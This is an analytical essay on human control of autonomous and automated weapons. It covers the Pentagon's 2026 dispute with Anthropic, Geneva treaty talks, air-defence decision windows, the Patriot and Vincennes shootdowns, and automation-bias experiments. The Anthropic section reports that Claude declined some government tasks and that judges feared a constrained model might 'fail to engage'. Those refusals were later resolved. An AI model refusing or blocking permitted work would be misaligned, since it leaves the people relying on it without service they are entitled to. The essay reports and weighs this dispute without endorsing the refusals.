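Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A programme manager who hears this from the secretary and has trouble reaching an expert on the tenets will probably give the tenets low priority.

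### When the supplier insists on a person

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026).

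Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons rested largely on accuracy, although Amodei's wording sounds like a moral objection. In its public statement, the company accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable and said the Pentagon had not accepted. A good enough model would remove this objection, but not Sir Roger Carr's objection that autonomous weapons are fundamentally wrong.

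The government argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier's restrictions could make a system fail during an operation. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as the Pentagon.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges noted that Claude had already declined some tasks for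 government users and thought it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

The evidence for that fear was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

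In October, seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

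Both sides had a valid engineering argument. The directive counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, so a defence system that does not fire at an incoming missile has failed, just as one that shoots down an airliner has. But it also requires testing that gives sufficient confidence in a weapon before anyone fields it, which is close to what Anthropic was asking for. The judges had to decide whether the designation was lawful, and their rulings do not establish how reliably Claude could identify a target.

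Memorandum 11 later turned the government's position into purchasing policy. Agencies must make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. A supplier can still build an approval step into a weapon if the Pentagon wants one, but will find it much harder to insist on one if the Pentagon doesn't.

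### Meaningful human control

Outside the United States, the best-known standard is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The group started from the premises that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is happening, is not really in control.

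The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" rules out an operator who approves everything, but it does not specify how much an operator must know or how long a decision must take. That vagueness helped the phrase spread, because governments that disagreed about particular weapons could all support it.

The American delegation to the talks in Geneva objected to the word "control". In a 2018 paper, it argued that an operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, for example by approving each suggested strike by reflex, while a commander can use judgment in deciding to let an automated weapon work alone. Article 36 shares the concern about operators who approve strikes by reflex, but the two disagree over whether judgment before launch is enough. The answer depends on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will encounter.

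The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

The group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase seems to be a compromise between the American term "judgment", the campaigners' term "control" and the British qualifier "context-appropriate". More usefully for designers, the group has also discussed limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation.

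Governments' positions differ both on what people must do and on whether a treaty should require it:

| | Human role | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of judgment, which can come before launch | Has preferred existing law and voluntary commitments |
| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should choose its form | Has opposed them |
| China | Would ban only a narrowly defined class of weapons | Has supported them for that class |
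| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Has argued that existing law is enough |
| Red Cross | People must be able to understand, predict and limit a weapon's effects | Wants a treaty |

In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention for their whole task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five traits to count. Adding a working off switch could therefore take a weapon out of the banned class, even if nobody had time to use the switch.

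Britain's standard could also allow weapons that attack by themselves. Its 2022 policy on military AI accepts either real-time human supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. This is consistent with Britain's earlier promise that its weapons would always be under human control, provided that "control" includes a decision made before launch.

The Red Cross wants the strictest rules. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, it again urged governments to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. According to Anews, the Red Cross also regretted that the conference had not given negotiators a clear mandate for a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

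The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. This goes beyond discussion, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The governments that preferred existing law have not had to change their position.

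### What an engineer could measure

Suppose an engineer has to show that a new drone complies with these texts. Most of them contain something to test, but hardly any give a pass mark:

| Requirement | A possible test | The missing number |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the intended time and area (Directive 3000.09) | Fly many simulated missions and count attacks outside the limits | How many are acceptable |
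| Make the controls understandable (Directive 3000.09) | Ask trained operators what the drone will do next, and time them switching it off | The share who must be right, and the time allowed |
| Allow corrective action (Memorandum 11) | Introduce a fault and measure the delay before an operator corrects it | The longest acceptable delay |
| Record how the drone selected its targets (Senate bill) | Have investigators reconstruct an attack from the records alone | How complete the reconstruction must be |
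| Limit targets, duration, area and scale (Geneva talks) | Check whether the drone obeys each limit | The limits themselves |

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the missing numbers. If an attack has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 100 goes wrong, the engineer needs about 300 trials without a mistake. For one in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000. The directive's wording, "sufficient confidence", could mean either. Even 3,000 flawless trials over a desert would provide little evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city.

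Human judgment is harder to measure than compliance with a time limit. An engineer can determine whether an operator had a chance to judge from the time available, the information on the screen and the delay before a stop command takes effect. Evaluators could test whether operators use that chance by planting false targets in an exercise and counting how many attacks the operators reject. None of these texts appears to require such a test.

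A single minimum time for human consideration across all weapons would be a mistake. If the law required 30 seconds before every shot, a ship's crew could not stop a missile that arrives in 25, yet 30 seconds may be far too short to decide whether to strike an apartment building full of people. The American argument for flexibility is sound to that extent, but it gives no reason for a programme office to avoid choosing numbers for a particular weapon in a particular kind of place.

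The directive already gives officials a way to do this by making the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and for turning the department's AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements". For a drone that hunts radars, such a requirement might allow no more than one attack in 1,000 on anything else and require a stop command to work within two seconds. The senior reviewers would then have to decide whether one in 1,000 was good enough, and put their names to a figure that investigators could later check.

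## Supervising air defences that must react in seconds

Requiring human approval is hardest when missiles are approaching a ship or base. The time available depends mostly on the missile's speed and the curve of the Earth, so an engineer can estimate it before anyone builds the defensive weapon.

### Calculating the decision window

Suppose a sensor detects a missile at distance D, the missile flies at speed v, and the defender must destroy it before it comes closer than distance d. Then:

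decision window = (D − d) / v − tracking time − interceptor's flight time

Tracking takes time because the radar has to observe an object more than once to work out its course and speed. The interceptor also takes time to reach the object, so the crew cannot wait until the last moment to decide.

For example, a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The Earth's curve hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away, based on the common approximation 4.12 × (√20 + √5), with heights in metres and the result in kilometres. The ship must stop the missile before it comes within 5 kilometres, and tracking and the interceptor's flight take 10 seconds each.

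| Missile's speed | Time from detection to 5 km | Decision window for one missile | Time for each of four arriving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 75 seconds | 55 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 800 metres per second | 28 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |

An officer with 55 seconds could ask whether a friendly helicopter is due from that direction. An officer with 8 seconds can do little more than accept or reject the label on the screen, and one with 2 seconds may not have time to read it.

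These figures assume that the first interceptor hits. If the crew wants five seconds to see whether it missed and another ten for a second interceptor to reach the missile, each window shrinks by 15 seconds, leaving 40 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor about seven seconds before the radar had finished tracking.

Placing the radar higher gains much more time. A helicopter's radar at 500 metres could detect the same missile about 100 kilometres away. If the ship could use that information, its window against the faster missile would grow from 8 seconds to about 100.

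### What the crew decides in each mode

Air attacks gave the American military its first reason to automate large weapon systems. CNAS traces this to the Japanese suicide raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of atomic bombers. From the late 1950s, the SAGE network combined reports from radars around the United States and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft, but the operators still gave the order to attack.

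Later systems added modes in which software starts the attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of the Pentagon's directive, put the number of militaries that have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s at about 40 in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Three American systems show how much the person's job can vary:

| System and mode | What starts an attack | What the person can do |
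|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | An operator authorises it | Refuse, or abort the interceptor in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Software | Halt the attack, or abort the interceptor in flight |
| Phalanx, manual | An operator fires after the system recommends it | Refuse |
| Phalanx, automatic | Software | Hold fire or override the gun |
| Aegis, with automatic rules | Software, when an object meets conditions the crew has entered | Change the conditions or override the system |

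In the automatic modes, the crew makes its most important decisions before a target appears, including when to switch modes. Horowitz describes a Phalanx operator turning on the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in. But a crew that waits to count the missiles loses some of the time it has to decide, so it may have to switch earlier. If it does, it has to judge what else might fly past while the gun is in automatic mode.

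The crew also decides what counts as hostile. Aegis can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and its operators write "doctrine statements" that define automatic actions for objects that meet certain conditions. Operators put a great deal of judgment into these statements, although NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, promotes Aegis as automation that "minimizes operator dependency". That description may be true at the moment of firing.

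Suppose a crew tells its system to attack anything that approaches from the north flying below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second. This rule covers the missiles in the example and excludes most airliners, but it also excludes an attack drone flying at 50 metres per second. If the crew lowers the minimum speed to include the drone, it needs another way to exclude friendly helicopters.

Finally, the crew decides when to hold fire. A Phalanx in automatic mode cannot shoot while "hold fire" is switched on. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that the cruiser Vincennes had one of its two guns set this way.

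Patriot's automatic mode gives operators fewer opportunities to step in. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the designers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot was an acceptable risk in a nuclear war, and there were few other objects at that altitude to mistake for a missile. Patriot watches lower, busier airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, was involved in early studies that found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

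The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's attitude to running Patriot in automatic mode. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for an operator to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost. The Army came to rely on automatic mode and reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

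Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

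The symbol was wrong because the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet. They were this broad because its programmers had based them on missiles from around the world. The British board thought the criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, probably because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying without a transponder but did not know they needed them.

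The Patriot crew could have rejected the computer's label, but they had little evidence against it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had focused on general types of threat rather than false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

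FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls them fully trained. Both may be right if the operators had just completed their course, which would make the content of that course even more important.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and rules of engagement. The British list is more useful to a designer because transponders will sometimes fail, and a friendly aircrew's survival should not depend on one.

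After the loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to let people check each target again.

Hawley describes how the precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor turned on its seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 and the interceptor destroyed it.

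The director's order had set off the attack, but he had not intended to attack anything. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The directive later addressed this kind of mistake by requiring controls to show operators what a weapon is about to do.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he could have stopped the attack after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Hawley seems right, since the director would first have had to realise that he had started an attack.

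The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This added a human check, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

Hawley counted only 11 engagements, including the two losses. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him it had "predicted everything that happened". He thought the Army had trusted the system naively and failed to see that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

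He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later added false alarms to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But in 2017 he wrote that the Army had not made the training much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Both civilian and military aircraft used the Iranian airport. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

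The mistake began when the ship's identification supervisor saw a military transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment picked up replies from a particular distance, and that setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. According to the inquiry, the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The Airbus sent only a civilian code throughout its flight.

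The crew then labelled the Airbus as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him but was still directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other sent books and equipment flying off the desks.

In the last minute or so, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, but the ship's recordings show that the Airbus climbed steadily and was at about 13,000 feet when the first missile left the launcher. The large screen could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have read the altitude on the console in front of him, but he relied on what his colleagues were shouting.

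Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The Airbus did pass through that altitude, but not until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

There are three possible explanations for the false report that the Airbus was descending. Navy medical specialists told the inquiry that stress may have led a key operator to distort what he saw to fit the attack he expected. The inquiry also suggested that he might have mixed up range and altitude. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, attributes the error to a change in track numbers. The system had changed the Airbus's number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old one to an American jet, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate report about the jet instead of the Airbus.

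The recordings partly support Cox. They show another aircraft numbered 4474 about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots one operator remembered for the supposed F-14, while the Airbus was flying at about 380. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but someone could still have asked for an aircraft by its old number. If so, the designers share more of the blame than the original inquiry suggested. Either way, the computer had the right altitude for the Airbus.

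The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after radar first detected the aircraft. Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. The formula therefore gives the most time a person could have, and a captain who is also fighting gunboats has less.

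Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference, because an aircraft could still attack from that height. He also argued that the crew would have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they had first classed the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile. Under Additional Protocol I, by contrast, a person whose status is in doubt must be presumed to be a civilian.

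But that default did not make the shot inevitable. The crew of the nearby frigate Sides also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Their captain saw it climbing, detected none of an F-14's radar emissions and judged that it was not a threat to his ship. Cox writes that the captain took it for an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. He was under less pressure than Rogers, since the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

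American crews had also learned from experience to expect military aircraft. In the month before the attack, they had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft by radio and only two airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. The crew of the Vincennes repeatedly warned the Airbus on emergency frequencies, but the inquiry concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening to those frequencies.

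The inquiry found no negligence and called Rogers's decision prudent given the information he had. Cox reports that some naval officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had put him in that position, and that he had entered Iranian waters chasing the boats. A commander who takes a ship close to an enemy airfield has less time to decide once an aircraft takes off.

### Two opposite mistakes

The operators who shot down the Tornado trusted incorrect information from their computer, while the officers responsible for identifying the Airbus did not check its altitude, which their computer showed correctly. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on his ship's combat system.

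A general instruction to trust the machine less could have saved the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew could have saved the Airbus by trusting it more, so neither rule would have been safe for both crews. A person authorised the attack in each case, so requiring human approval would have changed nothing. Psychologists call the Patriot crew's kind of mistake automation bias, but the officers on the Vincennes trusted one another too much.

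Independent evidence could have helped in both cases. With a working link to headquarters, the Patriot crew might have learned that a friendly aircraft was coming home. A glance at a console would have shown the Vincennes's officers that the Airbus was climbing, and a message from the Sides might have made them look. These checks take only seconds, but the crew must have the information available and be in the habit of using it.

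Designers can make some checks quicker. The inquiry recommended considering an altitude display on the Vincennes's large screen and making the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". Crews have since shot down other airliners, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, both of which are covered in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators.

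### Automatic guns against drones

Soldiers without a cruiser or Patriot battery to protect them now face the same problem with small drones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*.

JURIST cites Bullfrog as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field, but this description does not show that Bullfrog is autonomous. A gun that aims itself is still semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target. Bullfrog is autonomous only if it can choose a drone and fire by itself.

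Drones fly slowly compared with missiles, but defenders often detect them late. Suppose a gun detects a drone 1,000 metres away, approaching at 30 metres per second, and must stop it before it comes within 200 metres. If tracking takes two seconds and the bullets take one second to arrive, the operator has about 24 seconds to decide. If ten drones arrive together, the operator has about 2.4 seconds for each. If trees hide a single drone until it is 300 metres away, the operator has about a third of a second.

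The operator could therefore approve each shot against a single drone over open ground, but would need an automatic mode against a swarm or a drone that appears from behind trees. Commanders would have to decide beforehand when to use the automatic mode. If the gun defended a base with people in it, the exemption from senior review that covers the Phalanx could apply.

A gun can recognise a drone without being able to determine whose it is. Many small drones carry no transponder, so a friendly one may look exactly like an attacker, as the Tornado did to Patriot. Bullets that miss the drone could also kill people in an apartment block behind it, although the same burst would be safe over the sea. The crew therefore needs to block certain directions of fire even if the gun identifies every drone correctly.

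### Why people are different

Many people who accept a gun that fires automatically at missiles would reject one that fires automatically at people. Horowitz told Schneider that AI safety researchers are probably most worried about AI deciding who lives and dies, and that people in that debate often overlook how long weapons such as the Phalanx have been in use.

Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. Someone running at 7 metres per second reaches a checkpoint 100 metres away in about 14 seconds, which is as long as a crew has for each of four slower missiles in the first example. Yet many supporters of automatic missile defence would still want a soldier to decide whether to shoot the runner.

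An incoming missile is easier to recognise than a human attacker, because very few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 800 metres per second, 5 metres above the sea. A person running towards a checkpoint may be attacking, fleeing or hurrying to work, and a weapon cannot distinguish these cases by speed. A designer might be tempted to use age and sex instead. In 2023 the State of Palestine warned negotiators in Geneva that a system could treat all men of military age as combatants, JURIST reports.

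The harm from a mistake also differs. If a ship destroys a harmless drone over open water, the only loss is the drone. The moral arguments for human judgment hardly apply to a missile with nobody aboard, but they apply in full to the runner, who might stop and raise both hands at the last moment.

A fixed defensive gun is also easier to contain, because it protects one ship or base and its crew can switch it off. In April 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks proposed that states confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and ensure that people can deactivate them in time. A ship's gun can nearly meet both conditions, though its crew may have very little time to deactivate it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, mainly about cyber defence, similarly suggests that rules should distinguish contained effects from uncontained ones and reversible actions from irreversible ones. Destroying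 a missile over empty sea would count as contained but irreversible.

Elliot Winter, a law lecturer writing in JURIST, wants more than the chair proposed and thinks it safest to keep every autonomous weapon under an operator's direct control. That would protect a passing airliner only if the operator recognised it as one. On a ship facing four fast missiles, the operator would have two seconds for each, and the crew might be killed as a result.

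One compromise would allow automatic fire at missiles but require human approval for crewed aircraft. This fits the early Patriot research and most of the moral arguments. But the rule works only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft, and in 2003 Patriot misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there was none. A force using this rule also needs narrow criteria for identifying missiles, based on the types its enemy has, and flight routes that keep its own aircraft away from batteries in automatic mode.

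## How well people check a machine's identification

Requiring a person to approve attacks prevents mistakes only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not notice its error. Psychologists have measured how often people notice such errors, mostly by testing students in simple simulations.

### What a check removes

The recogniser in the earlier example flagged 190 military vehicles and 196 civilian ones. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag before an attack and rejects 10% of the military vehicles and 70% of the civilian ones. The reviewer approves 171 military and 59 civilian vehicles, so 74% of the approved targets are military, up from 49% of those flagged. The review spares 137 civilian vehicles but also 19 military ones.

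If the reviewer instead trusts the machine and rejects only 10% of the civilian vehicles, 171 military and 176 civilian vehicles remain. The military share drops back to 49%, the same as if the reviewer had rejected every tenth flagged vehicle without looking.

If the reviewer rejects a share a of the correct flags and a share b of the false ones, the check multiplies the ratio of military to civilian targets by (1 − a) / (1 − b). The first reviewer triples the ratio (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), while the trusting reviewer leaves it unchanged.

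A human check, like the second sensor in the earlier example, helps only where the person's errors differ from the machine's. Suppose 120 of the 196 civilian vehicles are old army trucks that farmers now drive, and the software misread the other 76 because of the ground around them. A reviewer with the same picture might reject 90% of the 76 but only 10% of the trucks. That would remove about 80 of the 196, and 60% of the approved targets would be military. A reviewer who knew about the farmers could do much better. A reviewer's score on ordinary pictures can also overstate how well they catch the software's errors, because some of the pictures that fooled the software will fool people too.

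A commander who expects a reviewer to catch mistakes may also choose a lower firing threshold. The next table compares the original threshold with the stricter one from the earlier example, which flagged 140 military and about 20 civilian vehicles:

| Threshold and reviewer | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, no reviewer | 190 | 196 | 49% |
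| Lower, attentive reviewer | 171 | 59 | 74% |
| Lower, trusting reviewer | 171 | 176 | 49% |
| Stricter, no reviewer | 140 | 20 | 88% |
| Stricter, attentive reviewer | 126 | 6 | 95% |

If the commander lowers the threshold because someone is checking, but that person trusts the machine, the force attacks 176 civilian vehicles instead of 20. Even with the attentive reviewer, the force attacks more civilian vehicles at the lower threshold than the machine would alone at the higher threshold, though it also misses fewer military ones.

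### Missed events and false prompts

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives detailed figures for an experiment of this design with 80 students.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

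Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that such results should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused, and the students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

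On average, the students who followed the false instructions estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Despite their general doubts about the aid, they obeyed it without glancing at a gauge.

In a weapon, a false instruction is like the recogniser flagging a civilian vehicle, and an unannounced event is like it overlooking a military vehicle. A reviewer who sees only the flags cannot catch the overlooked vehicle. The students missed about 40% of the unannounced events even though they could have seen them.

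### Recommending, approving and vetoing

A designer can ask the operator to choose a target, approve the machine's choice, or veto it. Cummings and Guerlain studied this design choice in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, for a new version of the Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight. They gave 64 engineering students paper mock-ups of two displays for deciding which missile to send to a new target. Both displays showed data on the missiles, and one also marked the missiles the computer suggested.

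The test showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve performance, so the designers kept automation to a minimum for the retargeting decision. Cummings and Guerlain reasoned that an operator who only confirms a computer's choice skips the earlier steps of the decision, and so may not know enough to see that the choice is wrong. For example, an operator might know from an intelligence report that another target will soon appear nearby, which would be a reason to hold back a particular missile. The computer would not have this information, and an operator who had not compared the missiles might not realise that it mattered.

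In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, some of them military, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences, with one of four levels of computer help. At the highest level, the software gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it. They found evidence of automation bias at that level, although such a small experiment can only be suggestive.

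Approval and veto differ most when the operator is distracted. If the operator looks away for a minute, an approval rule delays the attack, while a veto rule lets it go ahead. JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay from a NATO-accredited air power centre, recommends approval over veto to keep operators engaged, except when there is almost no time. This advice seems sensible, but it isn't a measurement of how operators perform under either rule.

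### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the person then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

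People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after advice from the "AI". The rate was highest, at 25%, among people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16%, among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. The lower rate among people with the most background is less certain than the sample size suggests, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9.

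Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since participants had good reason to take advice. They identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier aircraft, for which participants could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the young civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

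In the older study, Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would identify aircraft in a real crisis. But the cadets did differ from the public, so error rates from civilian volunteers may overstate how often soldiers would err.

It is less clear that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the groups may also have differed because West Point selects its students and the two surveys were three years apart. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

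They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is weak evidence of distrust in AI, because it appears to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even those who were already right.

The West Point experiment did not test whether cadets would notice something the machine had failed to report, so it neither supports nor contradicts that part of Skitka's findings. Researchers wrote the advice and labelled some of it as coming from an algorithm, so the experiment did not test a current AI model either. A modern system could add a fluent explanation for identifying the aircraft as hostile, which might help a cadet find the mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

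### Why attention falls as the machine improves

A reviewer who spends a minute on each of a recogniser's flags will, on average, find an error every two minutes if half the flags are wrong, every 50 minutes if one in 50 is wrong, and every 17 hours or so if one in 1,000 is wrong. When errors are this rare, a reviewer who approves every flag without looking will be almost as accurate and finish sooner.

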